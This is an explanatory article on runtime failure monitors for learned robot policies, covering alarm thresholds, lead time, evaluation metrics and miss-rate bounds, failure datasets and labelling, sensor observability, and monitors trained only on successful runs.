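# Failure detection and early warning in robots: what monitor scores show about safe deployment

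## What a robot failure monitor does

A runtime failure monitor is a program that checks a robot while it works and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task seems to be going wrong. It uses data the robot already has, including camera images, joint positions, the robot's next motions, and sometimes the internal activations of the neural network that controls it. Engineers want such monitors because many newer robots learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody can list in advance the conditions under which a learned behaviour will fail.

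### Policies, chunks and runs

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into actions. Usually people steer the robot through a task many times, and engineers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the glass on the shelf") and outputs robot actions. RT-2, OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T are well-known examples.

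Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are versatile but brittle. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes that they can fail when there are changes in an object's shape or position, the lighting, or even the phrasing of the instruction. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which changes to the camera cut one VLA's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.

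Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes part of the chunk before the policy gets a new observation. In the standard setting that Agia uses, the policy predicts sixteen actions and the robot executes eight. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated arm 15 commands a second. At that rate, eight actions take about half a second, so a monitor that computes one score per chunk can be that late even without other delays.

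A run is one attempt at a task from start to end; papers also call it a rollout or an episode. A run normally ends when the robot completes the task or when a time limit expires. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) collected 1,562 simulated runs, and all 262 failures ended at the 220-step limit. Failed runs therefore tend to be longer than successful ones, which badly distorts some evaluations.

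### Score, threshold, response

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives a compact definition of the first two parts of a monitor. At each moment $t$ the monitor maps the record of observations and actions so far, $\tau_t$, to a single number $s(\tau_t)$, which is higher the less the run resembles a successful one. The alarm time is the first moment at which this score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

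If the score never crosses the threshold, $T_\delta$ is infinite and there is no alarm. Suppose the scores for five successive chunks are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm comes at the fourth chunk, and with 0.4 it comes at the third. But the lower threshold also triggers alarms in successful runs whose scores peak at 0.5.

A failure monitor, as defined here, only raises the alarm. The response comes afterwards, when the robot halts, slows down, puts the object down, starts over, or hands control to a person. Gao and colleagues say that detection cannot prevent harm unless someone or something can intervene in time. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: an immediate cut of power (category 0), a controlled stop followed by a cut (category 1), and a controlled stop with the power left on (category 2). Cutting the power can release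 a load, and a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

Some robots also have a separate action filter, which checks every command against fixed limits and changes or blocks any that exceed them, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. When a robot has both, it is hard to tell whether a low accident rate is due to the monitor.

### A glass of water beside a person

A robot arm carries a full glass of water to a shelf while a person stands next to the shelf. A good run lasts about ten seconds. This example and its numbers are invented, but they are enough to distinguish four things that people often call "failure".

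Suppose the glass is a blue tumbler and every glass in the training recordings was clear. This situation is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data used to train the policy. The arm may still deliver the tumbler without trouble, but a monitor that scores only how unfamiliar the scene is can raise a false alarm. In a simulated box-closing task, Agia gave a policy boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, and three detectors that measured how far the scene lay from familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run.

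A task failure is a run that ends with the task unfinished, whether or not it causes harm. If the arm stops halfway and holds the glass steady until time runs out, it has failed the task without harming anything. Agia defines policy failure "simply in terms of task completion", so this run would count the same as one in which the glass broke.

A hazardous failure is one that can injure someone or damage something, such as the glass slipping out of the gripper above the person's feet. Harm is the injury or damage itself. The entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers injury to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. If the glass misses the person and bounces off a rubber mat, the failure is hazardous but causes no harm.

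A robot can also cause harm while completing its task. Suppose the arm hits the person's wrist with its elbow, then sets the glass on the shelf, upright and on time. A program that only checks where the glass ended up will record a success. Luo and colleagues use the term "unsafe success" for cases where a robot reaches its goal but breaks a safety condition. They built 97 simulated tasks around this problem. In one, a bottle stands on a shelf as instructed, but is so badly supported that it may fall after the task counts as done. Four policies completed 33.7% of their runs but completed only 9.8% of all runs safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

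That rate is high partly because each task was designed to offer a direct but dangerous way to finish. Ordinary tasks give a better idea of how common the problem is. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. Fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still broke a rule in 18–28% of their runs, and in kitchen tasks 38–56% of each policy's successful runs did so. The rules are strict, and a policy can break one by tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees or nudging an object that isn't part of the task more than 5 millimetres. The scenes also contain no people. The figures are good evidence of careless motion in runs counted as successful, but little evidence of how often anyone would get hurt.

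### How a failing run unfolds

In the glass example, a run that ends badly might go like this.

| Time | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | The gripper closes too high on a wet glass | Cause |
| 5.0 s | The glass starts to slide | Onset |
| 5.8 s | Lowering the glass onto the table still works; a moment later it does not | Last moment at which the response helps |
| 6.9 s | The glass hits the person's foot | Harm |

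The cause may not be visible in the camera images when it occurs. Onset, the moment the run begins to go wrong, is set by a stated rule or by judgement, and in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) a language model makes that judgement. Lead time is the time between the delivery of an alarm and a specified later event, so it depends heavily on which event is chosen. An alarm at 5.4 seconds comes 1.5 seconds before the harm, 0.4 seconds before the last useful moment, and 0.4 seconds after onset. A paper could accurately describe this alarm as early relative to the harm or late relative to onset.

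The last useful moment is the hardest of these to find, because it depends on what would have happened if the robot had done something else. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) found it by experiment on a task similar to the glass example, in which an arm carries an object at top speed on a flat plate, held only by friction. They took a run in which the object fell and replayed it with an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on, they replayed the run with a later stop; if it fell, they tried an earlier one. The search ended at a time step where a stop saved the object and a stop one step later did not. They did this in simulation and, with many physical resets, on a real robot.

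The halving procedure assumes that once a stop comes too late, every later stop does too. That seems reasonable for an object sliding off a plate, but it is less obvious for longer tasks, where a robot may fumble an object into an awkward corner and then knock it free again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do not make this assumption. In simulation, they save the state of the robot and its policy at every chunk boundary, restart from each saved state several times, and count how often a given response still leads to success. The recoverability horizon is the last moment in a run at which that response could still rescue the task with a stated probability.

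How late an alarm can come and still be useful depends on how the robot can respond. Only 14 of 66 failed runs of one vision-language-action (VLA) model had a moment when the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a short scripted recovery, in which it pauses, lets go of what it is holding, backs off and tries again. In the other 32, neither response would have given the robot an even chance of success, whenever the alarm came.

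Saving the task and preventing an injury are different goals, though, and each has a different deadline for acting. Stopping the arm over an empty stretch of floor at 5.5 seconds loses the task but may still prevent an injury. If the arm is carrying a full glass, a hard stop can spill the water, while a gentle stop needs more time.

### Predicting, detecting and recognising afterwards

An alarm at 4.0 seconds would predict the failure, since the gripper still holds the glass firmly but the next chunk of actions would swing it sharply sideways. An alarm at 5.4 seconds, when the glass is already sliding, would detect a failure in progress. Once the glass is on the floor, a monitor can only recognise that the failure has happened. Late recognition can still keep the arm from sweeping on through broken glass, and it gives engineers a labelled recording to learn from.

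The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising from predicting. One component rates the risk in the current images, and another forecasts the risk that would follow from the actions the policy proposes. Other work describes this difference loosely. Agia's abstract describes methods that "detect impending failures", and the thesis defines its formal problem as judging whether the policy will fail if it continues. But Agia writes in the limitations section that the approach is "not targeted at predicting failures before they occur" and detects them as they occur.

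These statements are compatible if "failure" means that the task is unfinished at the time limit. By that definition, the glass run officially fails only at the time limit, so an alarm can come seconds before the failure even if the glass has already been on the floor for a while.

### Four numbers

Most papers summarise a monitor by its alarms over a set of finished runs. Suppose the arm makes 100 runs with the glass, and the monitor raises alarms as follows.

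| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Successful runs | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The true-positive rate is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm, here 32 / 40 = 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger one, here 6 / 60 = 0.10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm, here (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

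Plain accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor sorts correctly, would be 0.86 here, so balancing seems to make little difference in this example. It matters when failures are rare. With 5 failures in 100 runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as random guessing.

The two rates do not depend on how common failures are, so they are the same in a test set with many failures as in a workplace with few, provided the runs are otherwise alike. But a smaller share of the alarms is correct when failures are rarer. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the same monitor produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

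The fourth number, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with half credit for a tie. Computing it requires one score per run, often the highest the run reached. Suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every failure scores higher than every success. A high AUROC means that good thresholds exist for these runs, but finding one before the robot is deployed is a separate problem.

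### Three claims

A failed run usually counts as caught if the alarm comes at any step, a rule Agia states explicitly. So the 32 caught failures in the table may include some where the alarm came after the glass had landed. If 12 of the 32 alarms came too late to be useful, the monitor gave a useful warning in only 20 of the 40 failures, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.85.

The table also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose that in 35 of the 40 failures the arm merely stopped halfway, and in the other 5 it dropped the glass. The monitor could have caught 32 of the stopped arms and none of the dropped glasses, and its true-positive rate would still be 0.80. And if the monitor raised an alarm just before the arm's elbow struck the person's wrist, in a run where the glass then reached the shelf, that alarm is one of the six false alarms in the table.

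Saying that a monitor works can therefore mean three things. The first is discrimination, meaning that the monitor distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, and a table like the one above is direct evidence for that. The second is timely warning, meaning that the alarm arrives while a particular response can still help. Showing this requires knowing the last moment the response would help and when the alarm actually reached the robot or its operator. The third is less harm, meaning that the robot injures people or damages property less often because of the monitor. Showing this requires comparing the same robot with and without the monitor on the same work, and counting any harm the response causes, such as water thrown by a hard stop.

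Success at one does not guarantee success at the next, and is not strictly necessary for it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that a mediocre predictor can be worth having if its alarms come while an effective response that uses few resources is still possible. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of published monitors, likewise treats the usefulness of acting on alarms as a separate question that needs a controlled study, including errors and delays in the response. It concludes that neither useful warning of failure onset nor benefit from intervention has been established for the monitors it examined.

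A result about a robot failure monitor may support the claim that the monitor can tell failures from successes, that it warns in time, or that it reduces harm. A balanced accuracy of 0.85, on its own, supports only the first claim.

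## Collecting and labelling failed runs

Suppose the monitor on the water-carrying arm caught all five runs in which the glass fell. Its measured true-positive rate would be 100%, but five failures are too few to rule out that it would miss almost half of the dropped glasses in everyday use. Anyone who tests a monitor has to collect many more failed runs, then decide what counts as a failure and when each one began.

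### How many failures a test needs

A monitor's miss rate, $m$, is the share of failures it would miss in the long run. If the failures in a test are independent, the chance of catching all $n$ of them is $(1-m)^n$. A monitor that misses one failure in twenty has a 21% chance of catching 30 out of 30 ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$), so a perfect score on 30 failures does not rule out a 5% miss rate.

To find the miss rates that a perfect score does rule out, set the chance of getting one to 5% and solve for $m$:

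$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 30$ this gives 0.095. If the true miss rate were above 9.5%, fewer than one test in twenty would have no misses, which is what "at 95% confidence" means here. The approximation $3/n$ is close enough for mental arithmetic.

| Failures in the test, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
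| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The formula covers only tests without a miss. With 29 caught out of 30, the corresponding bound is about 15%.

The bound also assumes that the test failures resemble the ones the robot will meet in use. Thirty recordings of the same glass slipping from the same wet gripper provide little more evidence than one. Extra frames or camera views of a run don't increase $n$ either, though they are easy to count by accident. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,118 recorded policy runs on real robot arms. One version of the data stores every run three times, once per camera, and they warn users to keep all three copies together in either the training or the test data.

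Collecting many failures from a good policy takes a long time. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 6,000 runs to produce 299 failures. The recordings that Selvaraj and colleagues released last about 25 seconds on average, so 6,000 runs would take about 42 hours of robot motion, plus the time to put the objects back. If one failure in twenty is hazardous, collecting 299 hazardous failures would take about 840 hours of robot motion.

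### Where failures come from

Researchers who need more failed runs than existing data sets contain have to produce them. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot-learning data sets lean heavily towards successful demonstrations, and people often discard failed runs or label them only coarsely. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) assembled a test set from fourteen public collections and counted the failures available in each. In RH20T, a large collection of recordings in which people steer the robot, 838 of 12,625 eligible recordings were failures, or about 7%.

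The most direct way to collect failed runs is to run a policy and let it fail. Selvaraj and colleagues had seven policies attempt 12 tabletop tasks on low-cost arms, with one operator watching three robot stations. Of the 3,118 runs, 2,288 failed. These failures are valuable because nobody staged them, but they belong to particular policies at a particular stage of training. For example, all 270 attempts to clip a cable into place failed. If a policy never gets the cable near the clip, its runs can't show how a better policy would fail in the last centimetre. Retraining the policy also changes the mix of failures, so old recordings become less representative. Stopping a run before the arm hits something protects the robot, but the collision is then missing from the data.

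A second option is to disturb the environment. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, did this in simulation by shifting and turning an object slightly before each run and varying its friction. A scripted controller then ran as usual, and the simulated physics determined whether it succeeded. The failures are real physical misses, but the experimenter chooses how often each disturbance occurs, so their frequencies can't be used to estimate failure rates in a kitchen or a warehouse. If every failed run starts with a displaced object and no successful run does, a monitor can also score well just by recognising displaced objects. Bedi avoided this by disturbing every run.

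Causing errors deliberately gives experimenters more control over the failures they collect. For *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated failures by taking a motion planner that completes the task and replacing its commands at a chosen step with faulty ones. On a real robot, a person can steer the arm and make the mistake on purpose. Either way, the experimenter knows what went wrong and roughly when, and can cover errors that a policy would rarely make. But a deliberate mistake may look different from a policy's mistake, especially in the seconds before it, when the person steering knows what is coming.

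When a person steers the arm, the recording also lacks the actions a policy would have planned. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) faced this problem when comparing monitors in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. One monitor checks whether a policy's successive action chunks agree with each other, so they could test it only on a separate set of soldering runs carried out by a policy. They consider such runs more realistic than staged ones, but found fewer kinds of failure in them.

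Ye and colleagues also discarded simulated runs with unexpected collisions or jerky motion, to remove failures caused by flaws in the generation process. This makes sense for a data set used to teach a model to explain a known error, but it leaves a serious gap in a safety test, because unexpected collisions are among the failures a monitor most needs to catch.

The easiest way to get examples of failure is to edit recordings of successful runs. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions paired with successful recordings of real robots, so that a recording of an arm putting a glass on a shelf might come with the instruction to put it in the sink. In other examples they kept the instruction and replaced the final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened. *I-FailSense* (2025) also relies on mismatched instructions. Such edits can test whether a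 model detects that the result doesn't match the instruction, but not whether it detects a slipping grip, because no grip slipped in the original runs. The edited recordings also contain no moment at which the run began to go wrong.

Navasardyan and colleagues raise a more general objection to constructed failures. The way an example is built determines its label, so a detector can score well by recognising traces of the construction. Pacaud and colleagues compared their simulated errors with the failures of a real policy. They ran the policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures per task by hand, and found a similar mix of failure types. That supports their choice of types, but it doesn't show that each edited example looks like a genuine failure.

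Video generation may eventually narrow the gap. *FailureGen* (2026) describes a method that transfers the motion from a recorded failure to a new scene and generates the video with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The same motion may cause a different failure in the new scene, or none, so each video needs a new label. The video would also show the wrong failure if the world model predicted friction or contact incorrectly, and many real failures depend on these details.

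### The public data sets

Several data sets recur in work on failure detection. Their reported sizes are hard to compare because a "sample" may be a whole run, one step of a task, or a pair of images. Three newer collections, all from November 2026, are much larger than most of the older ones. Selvaraj and colleagues released one of them, from an evaluation called ArmnetBench. The other two are simulated. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records a single VLA, π0.5, on 85 tasks, and *LEAF* (2026) includes runs in which the robot tries to repair its own mistakes.

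| Data set | Size | Origin of the failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotFails | 10 real tasks; 144 labelled test runs | A person steers the arm and makes mistakes on purpose | Handling mistakes, wrong objects; harmless oddities labelled separately |
| RoboFail, public real-robot part | 30 runs, all failed | Scripted runs on a real arm | Kitchen tasks, each failure explained in writing |
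| RoboFAC | 9,440 failed runs (480 real), 1,282 successful | Scripted in simulation, staged by a person on the real arm | Skipped step, wrong object, wrong position, wrong orientation, bad grasp, bad timing |
| GuardianFail-36k | About 36,900 examples, half of them failures | Edited plans, instructions and images; altered actions in simulation | Five kinds of bad plan; execution errors such as a missed grasp or a wrong object |
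| UR5-Fail | 140 executed steps and 140 plans, about half of each failures | Policy runs on a real arm; edited plans | Failures in picking, placing and pushing; the same kinds of bad plan |
| ArmnetBench | 3,118 real runs, 2,288 failed | Policy runs | Outcome only |
| RoboFailAtlas | 124,354 simulated runs, 85,969 failed | Policy runs | 36 types, labelled in a subset of 29,500 runs |
| LEAF | 3,303 simulated runs, 2,260 failed | Runs left to fail, some with repairs | Failures followed by repairs or new attempts |

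GuardianFail-36k has images from before and after each executed step, and the text and one starting image for each plan. UR5-Fail also stores only images from the start and end of each step. Neither dataset records whole runs, so a monitor's accuracy on them cannot show whether its alarms would have come early enough.

Run counts need checking because papers report different numbers for the same dataset. Navasardyan and colleagues describe the public real-robot part of RoboFail as 30 runs, while Pacaud and colleagues list 153 execution examples and 30 planning examples, probably because they divided the runs into steps. For the real part of RoboFAC, Navasardyan and colleagues list 960 failures and 244 successes, exactly twice the 480 and 122 that Ye and colleagues report, so each run seems to appear twice. If so, the upper bound on the miss rate of a monitor that caught every failure would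 be 0.6%, but taking 960 as $n$ would give 0.3%.

In BotFails, Rolland and colleagues distinguish failures from harmless anomalies, such as a person walking through the background. Navasardyan and colleagues, however, counted a BotFails run as failed if any frame had an anomaly label, which gave them 108 failures and 36 successes. Some of those 108 runs may therefore contain only harmless anomalies.

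The public real-robot part of RoboFail has no successes, so a program that always raises an alarm gets a perfect score. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, a model trained on RoboFAC flagged all 30 RoboFail failures, but it also flagged 28 of 30 successes in a different set.

RoboFailAtlas has more than enough failures for a tight statistical bound. Even a rare type that makes up 1% of them would appear about 860 times. But the failures all come from simulation and a single policy, so the bound may not hold for a different policy on a real arm. ArmnetBench is a better match for real hardware, although all its data comes from three robot stations in one room.

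Records of failures from commercial robot fleets would address many of these complaints, but they seem to be almost entirely private. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 collections and kept fourteen, none of them from a commercial fleet. They mention one set of warehouse runs, used to test a failure detector called ARMOR, but note that it isn't public. Companies that run robots all day presumably have the most relevant failures, including the rare ones, but outsiders can't use them to check a monitor.

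### What a label lets one measure

Labels range from a single word per run to a time-stamped list of events, and some measurements are impossible without the right label. Here are the main options for the glass run, in which the grip starts to slip at 5.0 seconds and the glass hits a foot at 6.9 seconds.

| Label | In the glass run | What it lets one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the whole run | "Failed" | True-positive rate, false-alarm rate, AUROC |
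| Target that rises through a failed run | 0 at the first frame, 1 at the last | Nothing beyond the outcome; it serves as a training signal |
| Annotated onset | "Starts to go wrong at 5.0 s" | Delay from onset to alarm, and alarms that came before onset |
| Automatic event detector | "Glass moved in the gripper at 5.0 s; hit the foot at 6.9 s" | Lead time before a defined event; separate scores for hazardous failures |

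The outcome of the whole run is the easiest label to collect. In simulation a program can check it, and on a real robot an operator can record it in a second. Selvaraj and colleagues used three grades, including "suboptimal" for a task completed badly, but they gave that grade to only 106 runs. Each grade was one operator's judgement.

A single outcome label also hides failures that the robot recovers from. Zhao and colleagues show a run in which the gripper slips off a microwave door, tries again and opens it. If a monitor raised an alarm at the slip, it would count as a false alarm under an outcome label but as a correct one under their more detailed labels. Those labels record whether the robot resolved each local failure, tried again without resolving it, or did not try again.

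The rising target is a way to train a monitor frame by frame without anyone marking the onset. In ReAP, Liu and colleagues give every frame of a successful run the value 0. In a failed run with $T$ frames, numbered from 0, frame $t$ gets

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}$$

At ten frames a second, a 10-second recording of a glass run has 101 frames. The slip at 5.0 seconds is frame 50 and gets a target of 0.5. If the recording continues for another 10 seconds while the arm moves with an empty gripper, the same slip gets 0.25. Liu and colleagues reasonably chose this target because early frames of a failed run often look normal and should get low values. But the target depends on when the recording stopped and has no fixed relation to when the failure began.

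Someone has to watch the video to label when a failure begins. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) point out that data sets collected for training policies rarely mark the onset of a failure, and that labelling runs frame by frame is costly. They had people label the phase of the task, any failure and the moment of completion. In an electronics task, the phases were picking up the component, transporting it and inserting it. When they increased the number of labelled runs from 52 to 100, phase accuracy barely changed, from 93.1% to 93.6%, but average precision for failures, a summary of how many alarms are correct across different thresholds, rose from 46% to 72%. Labels for rare failures seem to help much more than additional labels for routine phases.

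Zhao and colleagues had two annotators independently review some of their runs, and the two agreed on the labels 92.5% of the time. Labels generated by Google's Gemini model agreed with the final human labels 82.2% of the time. These percentages are useful for judging the labels overall, but they don't measure how many seconds apart annotators place the onset of a failure. In the glass run, lowering the glass helps only until 0.8 seconds after onset. Two annotators who both correctly write "slip" but place the onset half a second apart can disagree about whether an alarm came before or after the trouble started.

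Hindsight also makes the onset of a failure harder to label. An annotator who has seen the glass fall can go back and find the bad grip at 2.0 seconds, although nobody watching live could have noticed it. Zhao and colleagues require the evidence for a task-progress label at a given time to come from that time or earlier. Onset labels would benefit from the same rule, or from two entries, one for the cause and one for the first visible sign.

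An automatic event detector avoids disagreement by applying a fixed rule. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can record when the glass moves more than 3 millimetres relative to the gripper, or when it touches a person. Fan and colleagues used rules of this kind for carried objects and accidental contact. On a real robot, the same rule needs a force sensor, a tracking system or a separate camera. The detector finds only events that somebody thought to define, and a badly chosen limit will be wrong in every run. Still, this kind of label is the most useful for safety, because it can show when a hazardous event happened even in a run that counts as a success.

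Which alarms count as false also depends on the labels. When Rolland and colleagues switched their soldering runs from anomaly labels to failure labels, their monitor raised the same alarms, but its score on normal frames fell by 23% because alarms about harmless anomalies now counted as false.

### When "failure" means that time ran out

In many benchmarks, a run counts as failed when it reaches a time limit. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) defines failure as the policy not completing the task within the allowed number of steps. In PhAIL, a benchmark in which a real arm moves items between bins, 61 of the 67 failures that Navasardyan and colleagues sampled were timeouts. Every failure in the simulated runs of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues was also a timeout.

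A timeout label doesn't distinguish between a dropped glass, an arm stuck against a shelf, and a slow but careful run that needed two more seconds. Selvaraj and colleagues used no time limit, but they cut successful runs at the moment of completion and let failed runs continue until the operator stopped them. The length of a run and the idle motion at its end therefore reveal the label, so the team advises users to train on clips of matched length.

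### Whether the sensors contain the evidence

Even with perfect labels, a monitor can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in its inputs. For example, it can't detect a glass slowly slipping if the camera sees only the back of the gripper and the robot has no touch sensor. Observability means that the recorded sensor data contain enough information to tell failure from success, and it is worth testing before spending months developing a better score.

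Bedi's test used failed runs that the robot had wrongly logged as successes. In simulation, a pair of robot arms either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. The robot reported success based on a simple check of joint data alone. Bedi kept 500 reported successes per task and checked them against the object's true position in the simulator, which showed that 238 were wrong in cube transfer and 159 in peg insertion.

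Bedi then trained two small classifiers for each task to detect these false successes. One used only statistics of the joint velocities over the whole run, and the other used only the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. On 150 held-out runs per task, they detected the following shares of the false successes.

| Task | Joint data | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
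| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

In peg insertion, the percentages correspond to 45 of 48 failures caught with the camera and 31 with the other sensor. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but although the camera missed only three failures, its true miss rate could still be about 15%.

Bedi calls the joint-data figures optimistic upper bounds, mainly because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of cube transfer, the velocity feature averaged 0.8598 in true successes and 0.8608 in false ones. The classifier could use this difference because the values within each group hardly varied. On a real robot, ordinary noise in the joint sensors would obscure the difference.

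Other features of the tasks also made the joint data look better. Bedi attributes the high figure for cube transfer to failures that changed the weight the arm carried, so these were ordinary failures that the robot's crude success check had missed. In peg insertion, the scripted controller had access to the peg's true position and steered the arm towards it, so the arm's path revealed how far the peg had been moved, whereas a learned policy would move differently. The two groups already differed in the first 100 steps, and part of the signal probably reflects the starting position rather than anything going wrong. The study also covers only two tasks and one random seed.

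The camera figures are probably optimistic too, because they come from clean simulated images in which a program could find the object by its colour. They are also based on the final image, so they show that a camera can recognise this kind of failure afterwards, which is useful for cleaning up training data, but not that it could give a warning.

Real video is harder to label. Navasardyan and colleagues tested thirteen vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, on recordings of finished attempts. The best balanced accuracy on precise assembly tasks was 0.60. In one run of another task, a bunch of grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera's view, but two other cameras showed it still on the table.

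A low score like this doesn't prove that the evidence is missing. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome, the strongest model's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, so the uncropped video already contained some of the evidence. Four of their fourteen sources also recorded force or sound, which the models never received. Force or sound may better reveal a peg that looks seated but isn't, though Bedi found no measurable gain from adding force data in simulation. One check is to ask people to judge the outcome from the same recordings the monitor gets. If they can't, repositioning the camera may help more than improving the model.

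### The case for doing without failures

Römer and colleagues train their failure monitor, FIPER, only on successful runs. They argue that failure prediction can't be treated as ordinary classification, which needs labelled examples of both successes and failures, because producing failures would often endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures is too wide for labelled data to cover. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) also train only on normal demonstrations, because they think nobody can list every possible failure in an open environment.

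This is a strong argument about training. A monitor trained to recognise six types of failure may miss a seventh, while a model of normal behaviour has a chance of detecting it. Successful runs are also enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms.

Successful runs are not enough to estimate the miss rate, since a successful run can't contain a missed failure. Römer and colleagues accept this in practice, because they tested FIPER on failures in five simulated and real environments. Testing is harder when failures take hundreds of forms. A test with 30 dropped glasses gives little evidence about whether a monitor would detect an arm tipping over a kettle, and the 9.5% bound on the miss rate applies only to the mix of failures in the test.

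Whether danger is a good reason to leave failures out of a test depends on the failure. Selvaraj and colleagues collected more than two thousand failures on real arms, so danger doesn't justify leaving out ordinary task failures. Researchers can often make tests with dropped or broken objects safer by using a plastic cup, a soft mat and a lower speed, although each of these changes the physics a little. Nobody should injure people on purpose to collect data. Simulation and padded dummies can replace some of that data, but where they can't, the miss rate for that hazard remains unknown.

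### What to record for a later audit

Many of these problems would be minor if the original log held enough detail for somebody else to relabel the runs. The *Data Pyramid* survey recommends recording the context before a failure, its onset, type and cause, the changes in the robot and the objects, any recovery, and the final result. For testing a monitor, the log needs some further entries:

- The starting conditions, including object positions, lighting, camera settings, the instruction, and the exact versions of the policy and the monitor. Selvaraj and colleagues did not record initial object positions, so nobody can recreate their runs exactly.
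- All sensor data with timestamps from one clock, plus the action chunks the policy proposed and the commands the robot actually carried out.
- The monitor's score at every step, the threshold in force, and the times at which the monitor computed an alarm and the robot or operator received it.
- The reason the run ended: completion, a time limit, an operator's decision or an emergency stop. Recording should continue for the same length of time after a success as after a failure.
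- Who labelled the run, by which rule, how sure they were, and whether they had seen the monitor's score.
- Collisions, spills, damage and near misses, in successful runs too.
- Runs left out of the data, with the reason. Selvaraj and colleagues excluded two runs with incorrect resets and any recordings that were corrupted or unlabelled.

The log must also show every intervention. If an alarm stops the arm at 5.4 seconds and the glass never falls, nobody can tell from that run whether the alarm was right. Some test runs therefore need the monitor to log its alarms without interrupting the policy, so that the run ends as it would have without a monitor.

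## Monitors built from successful runs

Römer and colleagues train their monitor, FIPER, without failed runs, using a method shared by several other monitors. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as two stages in a system called FAIL-Detect. Engineers first build a score that stays low during successful runs. They then compute it on further successful runs and set the alarm threshold above most of the resulting scores.

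This method includes no description of failure, so it works only if failing runs differ from successful ones in something the monitor measures, either the observations the policy receives or the actions it outputs.

### How unfamiliar the scene is

A camera image has too many pixels to compare directly, so most of these scores start from an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that the policy compresses each observation into. Römer and colleagues tested policies with embeddings of 64 to 512 numbers.

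A monitor could measure how far a new embedding lies from the average in successful runs, but plain distance ignores which combinations of values are normal. The Mahalanobis distance takes them into account. If $z$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ the average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

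Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they usually rise and fall together (correlation 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 4 for the first and 80 for the second, because one number is rarely high when the other is low.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to monitor vision-language-action models (VLAs). It computes the distance for each action in the chunk, using the feature vector just before the network's output, and keeps the largest. These policies turn random noise into actions, and the noise also affects the features. *VLA-FAIL* therefore uses the same noise every time, so that changes in the score come from the scene.

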